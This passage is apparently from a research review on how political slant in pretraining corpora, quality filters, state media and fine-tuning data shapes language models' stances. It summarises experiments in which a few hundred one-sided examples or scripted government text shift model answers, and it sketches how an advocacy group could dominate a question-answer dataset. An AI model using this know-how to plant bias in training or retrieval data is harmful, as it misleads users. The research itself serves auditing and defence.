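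Only 514 of 194,335 sampled documents took a position on migration, as did 104 of 193,447 examples from the fine-tuning data of the older Olmo 2. At the Olmo 2 rate, a dataset of 50,000 pairs would have about 27 that take a position on migration, so a developer would do better to search for every pair on the subject than to take a sample.

To compare the data with the models, the researchers used 239 policy statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement proposed free childcare for at least three days a week. The researchers gave the models each statement in 72 wordings and collected 30 answers to each wording. A model's stance on a policy was its average support across the relevant statements, on the same scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between the data's stances and the models' stances across the eight policies was 0.88.

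The correlation was 0.87 in an earlier version that used a weaker stance classifier and data from Olmo 2, so the result doesn't depend on one classifier. The correlation also appears in most of the base models, which matters to the debate over which training stage counts most. But it is based on only eight policies, and the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.88 with that few points runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Correlation also ignores overall level, so a model that stood 0.3 further to the left than its data on every policy would have the same correlation as one that matched its data exactly.

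It is also unclear whether the models got their stances from their own training data. The stances in the four pretraining sets correlate with each other at 0.93 to 0.997, so Falcon 2 would match Pythia's data almost as well as its own. The correlation between models and data is consistent with models absorbing the leanings of web text in general, but it can't show what would happen if a developer changed one corpus. Finding that out would take an experiment that changes only the data.

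The use of GPT-5.4 mini to measure stances may also inflate the agreement between the data and the models, because it is itself a language model. If it tends to label ambiguous documents as supporting the policies that such models favour, the data will look more like the models than it is. Human labels guard against this, and two people labelled 200 documents for the study. Their agreement was good on environmental protection (0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but much weaker on restrictive financial policy (0.48). A precise stance score means little when people disagree that much about what a document supports.

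### Supreme Court cases and the C4 corpus

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), Xu, Santosh and colleagues avoided the left-right label by asking about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. An existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. In one case, the court ruled that states could not ban religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic, and 77% of the Republicans surveyed and 29% of the Democrats agreed.

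The researchers searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, and had Llama 3 70B score each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly in favour). They asked eight models 30 times for their view of each case. For two Olmo models, the only ones trained on exactly the corpus they were compared with, the correlations between the models' answers and the corpus scores were 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than the 0.88 that Ceron and colleagues found, but they are less likely to be due to chance because they rest on 32 cases rather than eight policies.

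Most of the models showed no significant correlation with the opinions of the people surveyed. GPT-4o and both Olmo models resembled three of the corpora significantly more than they resembled the public, Democrats or Republicans. The corpora also differed from the people surveyed, so even a very large crawl may not reflect public opinion. People who publish web pages are not a random sample of the population, and some publish far more than others.

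Keyword search finds many more documents per issue than random sampling, but the results depend on the keywords, and the number of documents varies widely between issues. Xu and colleagues collected 2,005 documents from Dolma on a case about immigrants brought to the US as children, but only 57 on one about police entering private property without a warrant. The document scores had a correlation of 0.68 with one annotator's scores, compared with 0.76 between two annotators on a smaller set. The researchers found no significant link between the models' views and those in two post-training datasets, but these datasets had documents on only 15 and 10 of the cases, so the study could easily have missed a real link.

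Six of the eight models correlated significantly with the same three corpora, so the match is not specific to each model's own data. The six include GPT-4o and Gemma, whose training data are not public. The multilingual model BLOOMZ did not correlate significantly with these corpora, and the researchers suggest that its views may come from text in other languages.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) covers 15 political topics in C4, a filtered web corpus that Google used to train several older models. The researchers had a language model judge documents while playing people with different political outlooks, so that the labels did not depend on a single viewpoint. They also used equivalence tests, which can provide evidence that two sides are nearly balanced. An ordinary test that finds no difference does not provide this evidence, because the sample may have been too small.

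C4 leaned clearly progressive on gender equality, gay rights and abortion, but its economic topics were fairly balanced. In RefinedWeb, documents opposing free markets and deregulation outnumbered those in favour by almost three to one. Both findings could be right despite the apparent conflict, because the corpora and the categories differ. Ceron and colleagues put free markets, deregulation, privatisation and competition under one heading, so an article against selling off a water company might count the same as one against free trade. A developer can't safely assume that either study's balance on "the economy" holds for rent control.

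### What quality filters favour

A web page can supply an answer only if it passes a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents are good enough to train on. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The filter was a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from ordinary pages in Common Crawl. It gave a page a higher score the closer the page's vocabulary was to that of the first group.

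The web articles were chosen for popularity, which meant that links to them had received at least three upvotes on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 43% of Reddit's users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. In an open copy of the collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian were the largest sources. A particular group of readers and publishers therefore determined which writing the filter rates as good, even though the filter has no rule about politics.

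Gururangan and colleagues ran the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools to see whose writing it scored highest. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The filter's scores did not correlate with the factual reliability of news sources or with literary prizes.

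School newspapers are an unusual test, and the figures on wealth describe neighbourhoods, not the pupils who wrote the articles. But the penalty for writing in the first person matters for any disputed subject. A tenant describing a rent increase will probably say "I", while a landlords' association writes about "the market". Li and colleagues' scoring prompt for question-and-answer pairs also marked down personal accounts, so a pipeline that uses both tools penalises the tenant's account twice.

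Simple filtering rules can also affect whose views remain in a corpus. C4's builders dropped every document that contained a word from a list of obscenities or that their software gave less than a 99% probability of being English. A word list can remove pages about sexual health along with abusive ones, and text in standard English is more likely to pass a strict language test than text in a dialect or a mixture of languages.

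There is less evidence on more recent filters, and some of it is reassuring. Dolmino 3 is smaller and more heavily filtered than Dolma 3, but the ratio of left to right is almost the same in both (1.66 and 1.77). The stances expressed in the two collections on the eight policies correlate at 0.994. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation may have only a limited effect on a corpus's overall politics. However, partisan documents from the 94 news outlets fell from about 1.3% of the corpus to 0.12%. The mix of publishers changed a great deal even though the ratio hardly did, so a stable ratio doesn't show that a filter has preserved the range of voices.

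Perplexity filters, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, select text that a model finds easy to predict. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports tests of ten models on party texts in 37 languages, in which social-democratic parties' texts consistently had lower perplexity than those of far-left, far-right and nationalist parties. If the model behind a perplexity filter shows the same pattern, the filter will keep more text from the moderate left and less from both extremes. A developer may welcome that, but should choose it deliberately rather than get it as a side effect of a rule about fluent prose.

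### What left and right leave out

The perplexity results don't fit neatly on a left-right scale, since the far left and the far right are both at a disadvantage. The scale is also American, because the prompt that Ceron and colleagues used defines left as Democratic or progressive and right as Republican or conservative. In The Pile, Indian politics was among the 20 most frequent topics in both the left-leaning and the right-leaning documents, so the classifier sorted articles about Narendra Modi's government by the standards of American parties. Those standards don't clearly cover disputes over caste or regional language, and they can't be used to identify state media, which publish in favour of whoever governs.

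Religion also fits poorly on a left-right scale. The prompt lists "traditional values" as a right-leaning position, which may be one reason Christian faith was a frequent topic only on the right in Dolma 3. A Catholic page that opposes both abortion and the death penalty has to be classified as left or right. A corpus could contain hardly any Muslim or Hindu writers on marriage or debt and still pass the audit.

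A left-right measure can also miss differences of class and region. A city newspaper and a farmers' association might both count as right-leaning while disagreeing about water rights, land use and fuel taxes. The left-right ratio could stay the same even if a quality filter removed most of the farmers' pages. The school newspaper study could detect this kind of preference only because the researchers knew where each school was and could look up local house prices and education levels.

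These findings are all weak evidence about the French or Hindi part of a corpus, where other publishers dominate and people argue about other things. Ceron and colleagues removed text that was not in English, and Xu and colleagues asked about American court cases.

An auditor studying one dispute can use categories specific to it. For rent control, the auditor could record who published each page (tenants' groups, landlords, builders, city governments or researchers) and whose situation it describes. This might show that almost no pages describe the situation of people who are still looking for a flat. Counting left-leaning and right-leaning pages could miss this gap, even if the two were equal in number.

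## What one-sided documents do to a model

A corpus and a model can lean the same way without one having caused the other, so to test for cause, researchers have to add one-sided documents to a model's training and see what changes. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues did this with news that the Chinese government had scripted. Government news suits this test because it favours one side and its standard wording makes copies easy to trace. In the paper's other five studies, the researchers looked for the government's text in training data and for signs of its influence in commercial models.

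### Finding government text in a web corpus

Chinese newspapers print some articles because a central authority has told them to. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared this material, which they call state-coordinated media, with all 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl.

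The comparison was based on shared five-word sequences. Two documents matched if their similarity was at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no sequences shared) to 1 (all shared). To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

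About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to a model's training data on the subjects a government cares about most.

The researchers also searched for copies of Chinese Wikipedia's text in the same way as they had searched for the matches, and found that the matches outnumbered them by about 12 to 1. The paper also gives a ratio of about 41 to 1, but that figure is less fair because it compares copies found anywhere on the web with pages from Wikipedia's own address.

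Only 12.2% of the documents that matched state-coordinated articles came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most matching documents share only some of their text with an article, and many are web pages that combine material from several places. The researchers think that newspapers printing scripts account for some of the matches, but that official phrases spreading across the Chinese web probably account for more.

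### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could complete the government's phrases from memory. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the original ending, allowing for small differences. The five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases.

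In a sample of web text, 44% of the openings of the ordinary phrases had only one ending, compared with 6% for the state-coordinated phrases, so the state-coordinated phrases were not simply easier to guess. Many of the ordinary phrases were stock disclaimers, such as a notice that an article represents only its author's views.

The models had therefore very probably seen the government's phrases in training, though the test can't show whether the phrases came from a newspaper or the biotech company's website. A model can also complete a slogan without favouring the government in its own answers, so the researchers needed to test for favouritism separately.

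### Adding the documents to a model

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain a commercial model, so they used Llama 2 13B, an open model whose original training included very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles traced to government scripts.
- **Unscripted news:** other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length.
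- **General web text:** CulturaX documents of similar length, leaving out any that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers saved a version of each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Every version then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 6,706 instruction-answer pairs, nearly all in English. The baseline was Llama 2 with this fine-tuning and no added documents. All the versions answered 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the baseline's.

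After 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. This figure measures how often the answers shifted but not how far. The answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", give some idea of how far they shifted. The models with added documents had seen 64,000 examples when they answered it.

| Added documents | Answer, in summary |
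|---|---|
| None | Yes. The central government holds concentrated power. |
| General web text | Yes. The Communist Party leads the government. |
| Unscripted news | No. It is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system. |
| Scripted news | No. It is a democratic country, and its socialist system reflects people's democracy. |

All three sets made the model more favourable to China, so part of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The scripted articles had a larger effect than the unscripted news, though both come from state-controlled newspapers and cover similar topics in the same years. Language and journalistic style therefore cannot easily explain the difference. The likely cause is what the government put into the scripted articles, including its wording, emphasis and claims.

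However, the two sets were matched loosely, on topics as broad as business and finance, so they may cover different stories. The gap between them also doesn't measure the whole effect of state control, because the state controls the newspapers that published the unscripted articles too. Measuring that would require a fourth set, of Chinese news from independent outlets.

The slant survived fine-tuning on thousands of ordinary English examples, so a developer can't count on general post-training to remove what a model learned from one-sided documents. Translating the fine-tuning examples into Chinese weakened the slant somewhat. The slant also carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles. Repeating the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, led to the same conclusions.

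An anonymous referee for *Nature*, which published the paper, objected that commercial models are trained on government text mixed with neutral and critical material, while this small model was given almost entirely government text. Waight and colleagues replied that government text makes up a fairly large share of the CulturaX material on leaders and institutions, but they agree that they can't tell how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. Their model was also trained on the new documents last, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more. The 80% figure is good evidence that such documents can change a model's answers, but it is not an estimate of how much they have changed ChatGPT's.

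### Asking the same question in Chinese and English

Models draw more on Chinese training text when they answer in Chinese. If state-coordinated media influences commercial models, their answers about China should therefore be more favourable in Chinese than in English. To test this, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and asked nine people which answer was more favourable. For questions about China, the reviewers chose the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

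The researchers also used AI judges to compare more models on a larger set of questions. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company showed the bigger difference.

The pattern also appeared with 952 questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a small sample of ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, nearly half of the users wanted it to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work. Slanted answers to these requests could reach readers who don't know an AI model wrote them.

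These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media causes the change. Chinese writers free of government influence might still be more favourable to China than English-language writers. A model's preferences between countries can also come from post-training.

### The same pattern in 37 countries

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Most text in such a language probably comes from that one country, so the country's press should strongly influence what a model learns from that text. The researchers asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by Reporters Without Borders.

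The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the answers in its language were compared with those in English. Answers to questions about the United States and China, asked in the same 37 languages, generally did not show this pattern. This is evidence against the idea that some languages produce more positive answers about everything.

The result is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may differ from the others in many ways, including how much their citizens publish online and how freely they can criticise the government online. Of the six studies, only the Llama experiment changed a model's training data. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

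The commercial models in these tests are more than two years old, so the researchers repeated the memorisation test and both language comparisons on models current in 2026. Waight and Yang write in *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* that the findings held. Every newer model was more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, newer and larger models complete more of the phrases from memory.

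### State media in 114 languages

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much state media appears in web text in other languages. They define state media as news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. They took the outlets' web addresses from a database called State Media Monitor and extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, holds 118 million articles from 136 countries. About half are repeats from different crawls, which the researchers kept because they would also be in the training data of a model trained on these corpora.

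State media makes up a small part of the web in most large languages: 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages, for example. Its share is much higher in some smaller languages.

| Language | Share of all pages from state media | Share of those from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
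| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The Norwegian pages all come from independent broadcasters, so a high share doesn't always mean government propaganda. The outlets may also belong to a foreign government. For example, the database includes Radio Free Asia, which the United States funds.

Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, mainly because independent state media shrank. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the shares gives a rise from about 0.14% to 0.18% of English pages for controlled outlets and a fall from about 0.22% to 0.01% for independent ones. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the sharpest part of the change, which began in late 2024, to publishers that blocked web crawlers. A developer who respects those blocks may therefore end up with a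 more one-sided corpus even if no government pages are added.

One government can also publish far more than its opponent. For a case study of the war in Ukraine, the researchers had 215,984 English-language articles from Russian government-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. In most topics about Crimea, at least 95% of the extracted statements came from the Russian side. The two sides also described the same events differently. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it.

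### When the model reads state media while answering

State media can also influence an answer without being in the training data. Many assistants use retrieval, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. Li, Haider and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. When they gave four models articles from one claimant's state media, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was strongest when the articles were in English, which governments use to address foreign readers.

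Retrieving from the state media of all the claimants together made the answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the answer key. They describe this as a loss of factual accuracy. In a territorial dispute, though, part of the question is whose account to accept, and using Wikipedia as the key decides that in advance. It also favors models that retrieve from Wikipedia, which did better on this measure.

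Retrieval doesn't change the model, so these results don't show what training on the same articles would do. But they suggest that mixing opposing sources can reduce one country's advantage without making the answers more accurate.

### Why blocking websites removes only part of the text

Waight and colleagues' figures show that a blocklist, a list of websites whose pages the software discards, would do little to keep government text out of a Chinese dataset. Their list of known government and news sites covers 12.2% of the matching documents and 7.64% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. Blocking every site on it would lower the share of matching documents from 1.64% to about 1.56%, and about 97% of the documents removed would be ones that did not match.

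A blocklist also removes the wrong copies. It would remove an article on a government website, where the address shows the text's origin, but keep the same paragraph on the biotech company's website, where the address doesn't show it. Turning pages into question-and-answer pairs can make this worse. If software cuts the company's page into passages, one passage may be entirely government text, but its recorded source would be the company.

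WorldStateMedia has the same limitation because it identifies articles by their web address. This may be one reason it finds that state media supplies only 0.2% of Chinese pages, though the two studies also used different corpora and definitions of state media.

Comparing the text itself catches more copies. A developer can collect known government articles and discard any passage that shares long sequences of words with them. The comparison has to happen before a model rewrites the answers, because rewriting changes the wording but can leave the claims intact. It also works only for text already identified, and it can't distinguish a website that repeats a government statement from one that quotes it to criticise it.

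Removing state media discards a larger share of the text available in smaller languages. Blocking all of it would delete more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, including pages from independent broadcasters. A developer might do better to keep these outlets' news on uncontroversial subjects and exclude them only for questions about the governments behind them.

### Do the findings apply to ordinary advocacy and news?

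Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of text on a subject, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere. China's government meets the first two conditions and, through censorship, can also remove opposing views. A tenants' group or a landlords' association can't remove its opponents' views, and what both sides publish is a tiny part of the English-language web, so either group probably has much less effect on a pretrained model.

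The researchers tested one case outside the media, childhood vaccination schedules in 59 countries. They asked models, in each country's main language, when a child should receive a particular dose. Every model gave the American schedule most often. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's own timing an estimated 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and 17% if 98% did. Health ministries can therefore influence models too, but here the answers usually matched the dominant source, even in languages other than English.

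An advocacy group may find it easier to dominate a dataset of question-and-answer pairs than the whole web, because the dataset can contain very few pages on a narrow subject. Suppose a landlords' association issues a press release about a new rent law and 40 estate agents paste parts of it into their websites. A developer looking for passages about that law would find 41 apparently separate sources, nearly all repeating the association's claims. None of the six studies tested such a case, but the way government phrases spread in China suggests it could happen. Removing duplicate pages may not solve the problem, since millions of partial copies remained in CulturaX after its builders had done so. The developer would have to search for sentences that recur across sites and count each group of copies as one source.

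## What one-sided example answers do, and which training stage counts more

Waight and colleagues gave their model tens of thousands of raw documents. Web-derived instruction data enters training later and in much smaller amounts, but fine-tuning experiments suggest that even a few hundred slanted answers can make a noticeable difference. Models quickly pick up a stance from example answers and sometimes apply it to subjects the answers don't cover. Researchers still disagree about how much of an assistant's slant comes from this stage and how much from pretraining.

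### How quickly fine-tuning sets a stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' stances by repeatedly asking them the same 550 questions during post-training, 50 on each of 11 topics. The questions came from prompts written by people in 75 countries and called for a judgement rather than a fact, such as whether a country should stop immigration. The model answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the average over a topic's questions gave the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

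The researchers used two measures of change:

- **Drift magnitude** is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start.
- **Drift time** is the share of the stage's training steps that pass before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

Fine-tuning the same base models on two popular datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, gave different results. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, while Alpaca consists of instructions and answers written by a model. With WildChat, the probability that Llama 3 3B would be neutral on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, meaning that nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, the probability of neutrality hardly changed (0.01), and the probability of support for immigration rose by 0.15.

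These results match the stances in the data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions rather than to teach them opinions. The datasets also differ in style, subject matter and origin, so the comparison can't show that stance alone caused the difference.

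Alpaca's supportive answers may reflect general agreeableness more than politics. A dataset built from web pages might also teach an assistant to support the subjects it writes about, since people often write about things they favour. For example, a charity's page on fostering and a manufacturer's page on heat pumps both support their subject.

### Why preference optimisation changed less

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, using direct preference optimisation, PPO and SimPO. They describe the resulting changes as minimal. Most were small, but SimPO raised support on immigration by 0.18, slightly more than Alpaca had, and on climate change by 0.27.

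They attribute this to the datasets, where the better and worse answers mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. For example, if both answers support immigration but one is better organised, the model learns to organise its answers better.

To test this, the researchers had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as better, direct preference optimisation raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53. Marking the opposing answers as better moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO hardly changed the stance in either case, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version.

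*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of preference. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a preference for harmless options was absent after supervised fine-tuning and appeared during preference optimisation, which used pairs of chat answers. A related model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages, but its pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, and it never developed the preference.

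Gemini fits the usual pattern better. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that two Gemini models given only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished products on safety tests. The team doesn't extend this finding to other model families. Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's stance, but only if its answer pairs differ in stance. A developer who makes preference pairs from web text should check whether the preferred answers tend to take one side.

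### Spread to topics the examples never mention

For *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six topics. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side of one topic, leaving out questions that touched on the other five. They scored each model from −1 (all answers leaned left) to 1 (all leaned right).

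Both models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including ones they had not been trained on. Right-leaning answers about race, for example, made GPT-3.5 lean strongly right on science. Even 100 answers about gender and sexuality moved Llama 2 on the economy and race, in whichever direction the answers leaned. On immigration, where it had been nearly neutral, 100 left-leaning answers moved it to about −0.7, but 100 right-leaning ones hardly moved it. Partisan answers still shifted the model substantially when they made up about 2% of the training examples (1,000 mixed into Alpaca's 52,000).

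The size of these shifts is probably exaggerated. The paper's prompt template for generating responses asks for an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology", which ordinary users don't ask for. GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, though a different judge and a standard political questionnaire showed shifts in the same directions. And 2% is a large share compared with the Olmo 2 fine-tuning data mentioned earlier, where about 0.05% of examples took a position on migration.

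Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested the same idea on a newer model, GPT-4.1, with less openly partisan text. They wrote left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions in dry academic prose. Training on the left-leaning set moved the model's answers to the left on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and training on the right-leaning set moved them to the right. Neither set much changed the answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

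Everyday business material had nearly as large an effect. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved the model left about 90% as much as the left-leaning economics set did. Two sets of 62 answers about business and finance had about three quarters of the effect of the matching economics sets.

The same study tested framing separately from content. The researchers answered 100 food-safety questions accurately in a plain style, then rewrote the answers in the voice of a wellness magazine without changing their content. Training on the plain answers made the model slightly more sceptical of dubious health claims, while training on the wellness version made it much more credulous. The researchers also used 50 pieces of marketing copy for food supplements, each backed by research but emphasising whatever favoured the product. Before this training,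 GPT-4.1 scored 0.74 for pushing back when users described dangerous delusions. Its score fell to 0.59 after training on the marketing copy and 0.58 after training on the wellness answers. Checking the facts in a web-derived question-and-answer pair would not catch the wellness framing or the selective emphasis.

The effect seems smaller in some conditions. On an existing set of survey questions, right-leaning economics answers moved GPT-4.1's partisan score only from 0.05 to 0.01, and left-leaning ones moved it to 0.07. Gemma 3, an open model, shifted less than GPT-4.1. Adding an equal number of ordinary assistant examples roughly halved the left-leaning shift, which remained significant in all ten subject areas. It weakened the right-leaning shift more, leaving it significant in only two.

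Rewriting the economics answers in a typical assistant's tone also weakened the slant's spread to unrelated subjects. Pipelines that rewrite web passages in that tone may therefore reduce this spread, even though they make the slant harder for a reader to notice. The balanced answers also moved the model to the right of where it started, so balanced data does not necessarily leave a particular model's views unchanged.

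Graham and colleagues think the model infers what kind of person would write such answers and then answers other questions as that person would. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for a mechanism inside four models and distinguishes neurons that carry political stance across topics from those tied to one topic.

This spread is not always predictable. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained one model on examples supporting coastal American teams and another on examples supporting southern ones. They expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear lean. Narrow fine-tuning can evidently change political answers regardless of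 which politics the examples suggest, so an experiment needs a control model trained on comparable neutral examples. Graham and colleagues' economics result is more convincing because they had such a control and their two partisan models moved in opposite directions.

### What happens when both sides are present

A dataset built from web pages will usually include some answers from each side. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested such mixtures using survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers, including 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans. They trained three base models on reworded versions of some of the questions, varying the share of answers that matched the first group from 0% to 100%. They measured each model's agreement with that group as

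agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ is the number of answers that match the first group's majority and n₂ the number that match the second's.

On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples took the first group's side, the model took that side more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration remained when the researchers added general training data and when they used the full probabilities of the answers. The full probabilities matter because a model that has learned a 70–30 split exactly would still give the majority answer every time if only its most probable answer were counted. On questions not covered in training, the models moved in the same direction but less far.

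When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers came close to the proportions in the data, though the lean remained. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so the exaggeration might be weaker in them.

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo a political lean in Llama 3.1 8B. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of answers made the model agree equally with both sides again, however partisan it had been. Direct preference optimisation on a balanced set left the model close to its original lean, and correcting a strong lean this way took a clear majority of opposing answers. A developer who finds a slant in the fine-tuning data would therefore do better to correct it there than to rely on preference optimisation.

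The researchers also had partisan versions of Llama answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, including a set of school-level maths problems, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the partisan lean, though the questions had nothing to do with politics. This matters for pipelines in which a model writes or rewrites the answers, because checking only the political pairs could miss the effect. The effect may be weaker when the model rewrites a web page, since it then has less freedom.

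### The argument that post-training creates the slant

These experiments show what fine-tuning can do when researchers choose the examples. To test the effect of developers' own post-training, *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares the base and chat versions of models from seven companies in the United States, France and China. Bladon and Bent wrote short scenarios about two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft after it crosses the border, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably and swapped the order of the countries. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the models' preferences were generally consistent.

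They measured favour towards China in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing China over the other country. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for China. They describe six of the base models as near-neutral. They excluded the seventh, GLM's, from this claim because its results were so unlike the others that it may already have been trained on instruction data. The table gives the English-language results for the four Chinese companies.

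| Company and model | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 (excluded) | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, while its base version did not differ significantly from neutral. All three Western models moved against China. Six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region.

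Seven companies are too few to establish a general pattern. A split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance one time in eight. Without GLM, whose base version the researchers don't trust, the split is five to one, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance more than one time in five. A test that also uses the size of the changes gives stronger evidence of a pattern, with a p-value of 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China.

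The measurement method also matters. When the researchers let the chat models explain themselves in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's log-odds fell to +0.84, and it ultimately chose China and the other country almost equally often. The base version of Mistral, one of the six described as near-neutral, gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its score is weak evidence of its preferences.

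Bladon and Bent acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that a base model may have preferences that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Post-training could create a preference, or it could teach the model to answer in a way that reveals one it already had. They think Qwen's result suggests that post-training created the preference, at least in that model.

The paper's title is also misleading for anyone building a dataset, because post-training uses data too. The researchers could not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of the later stages, or tell whether any company intended the change. Slanted example answers could have caused some of the change.

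### Whether both stages can be responsible

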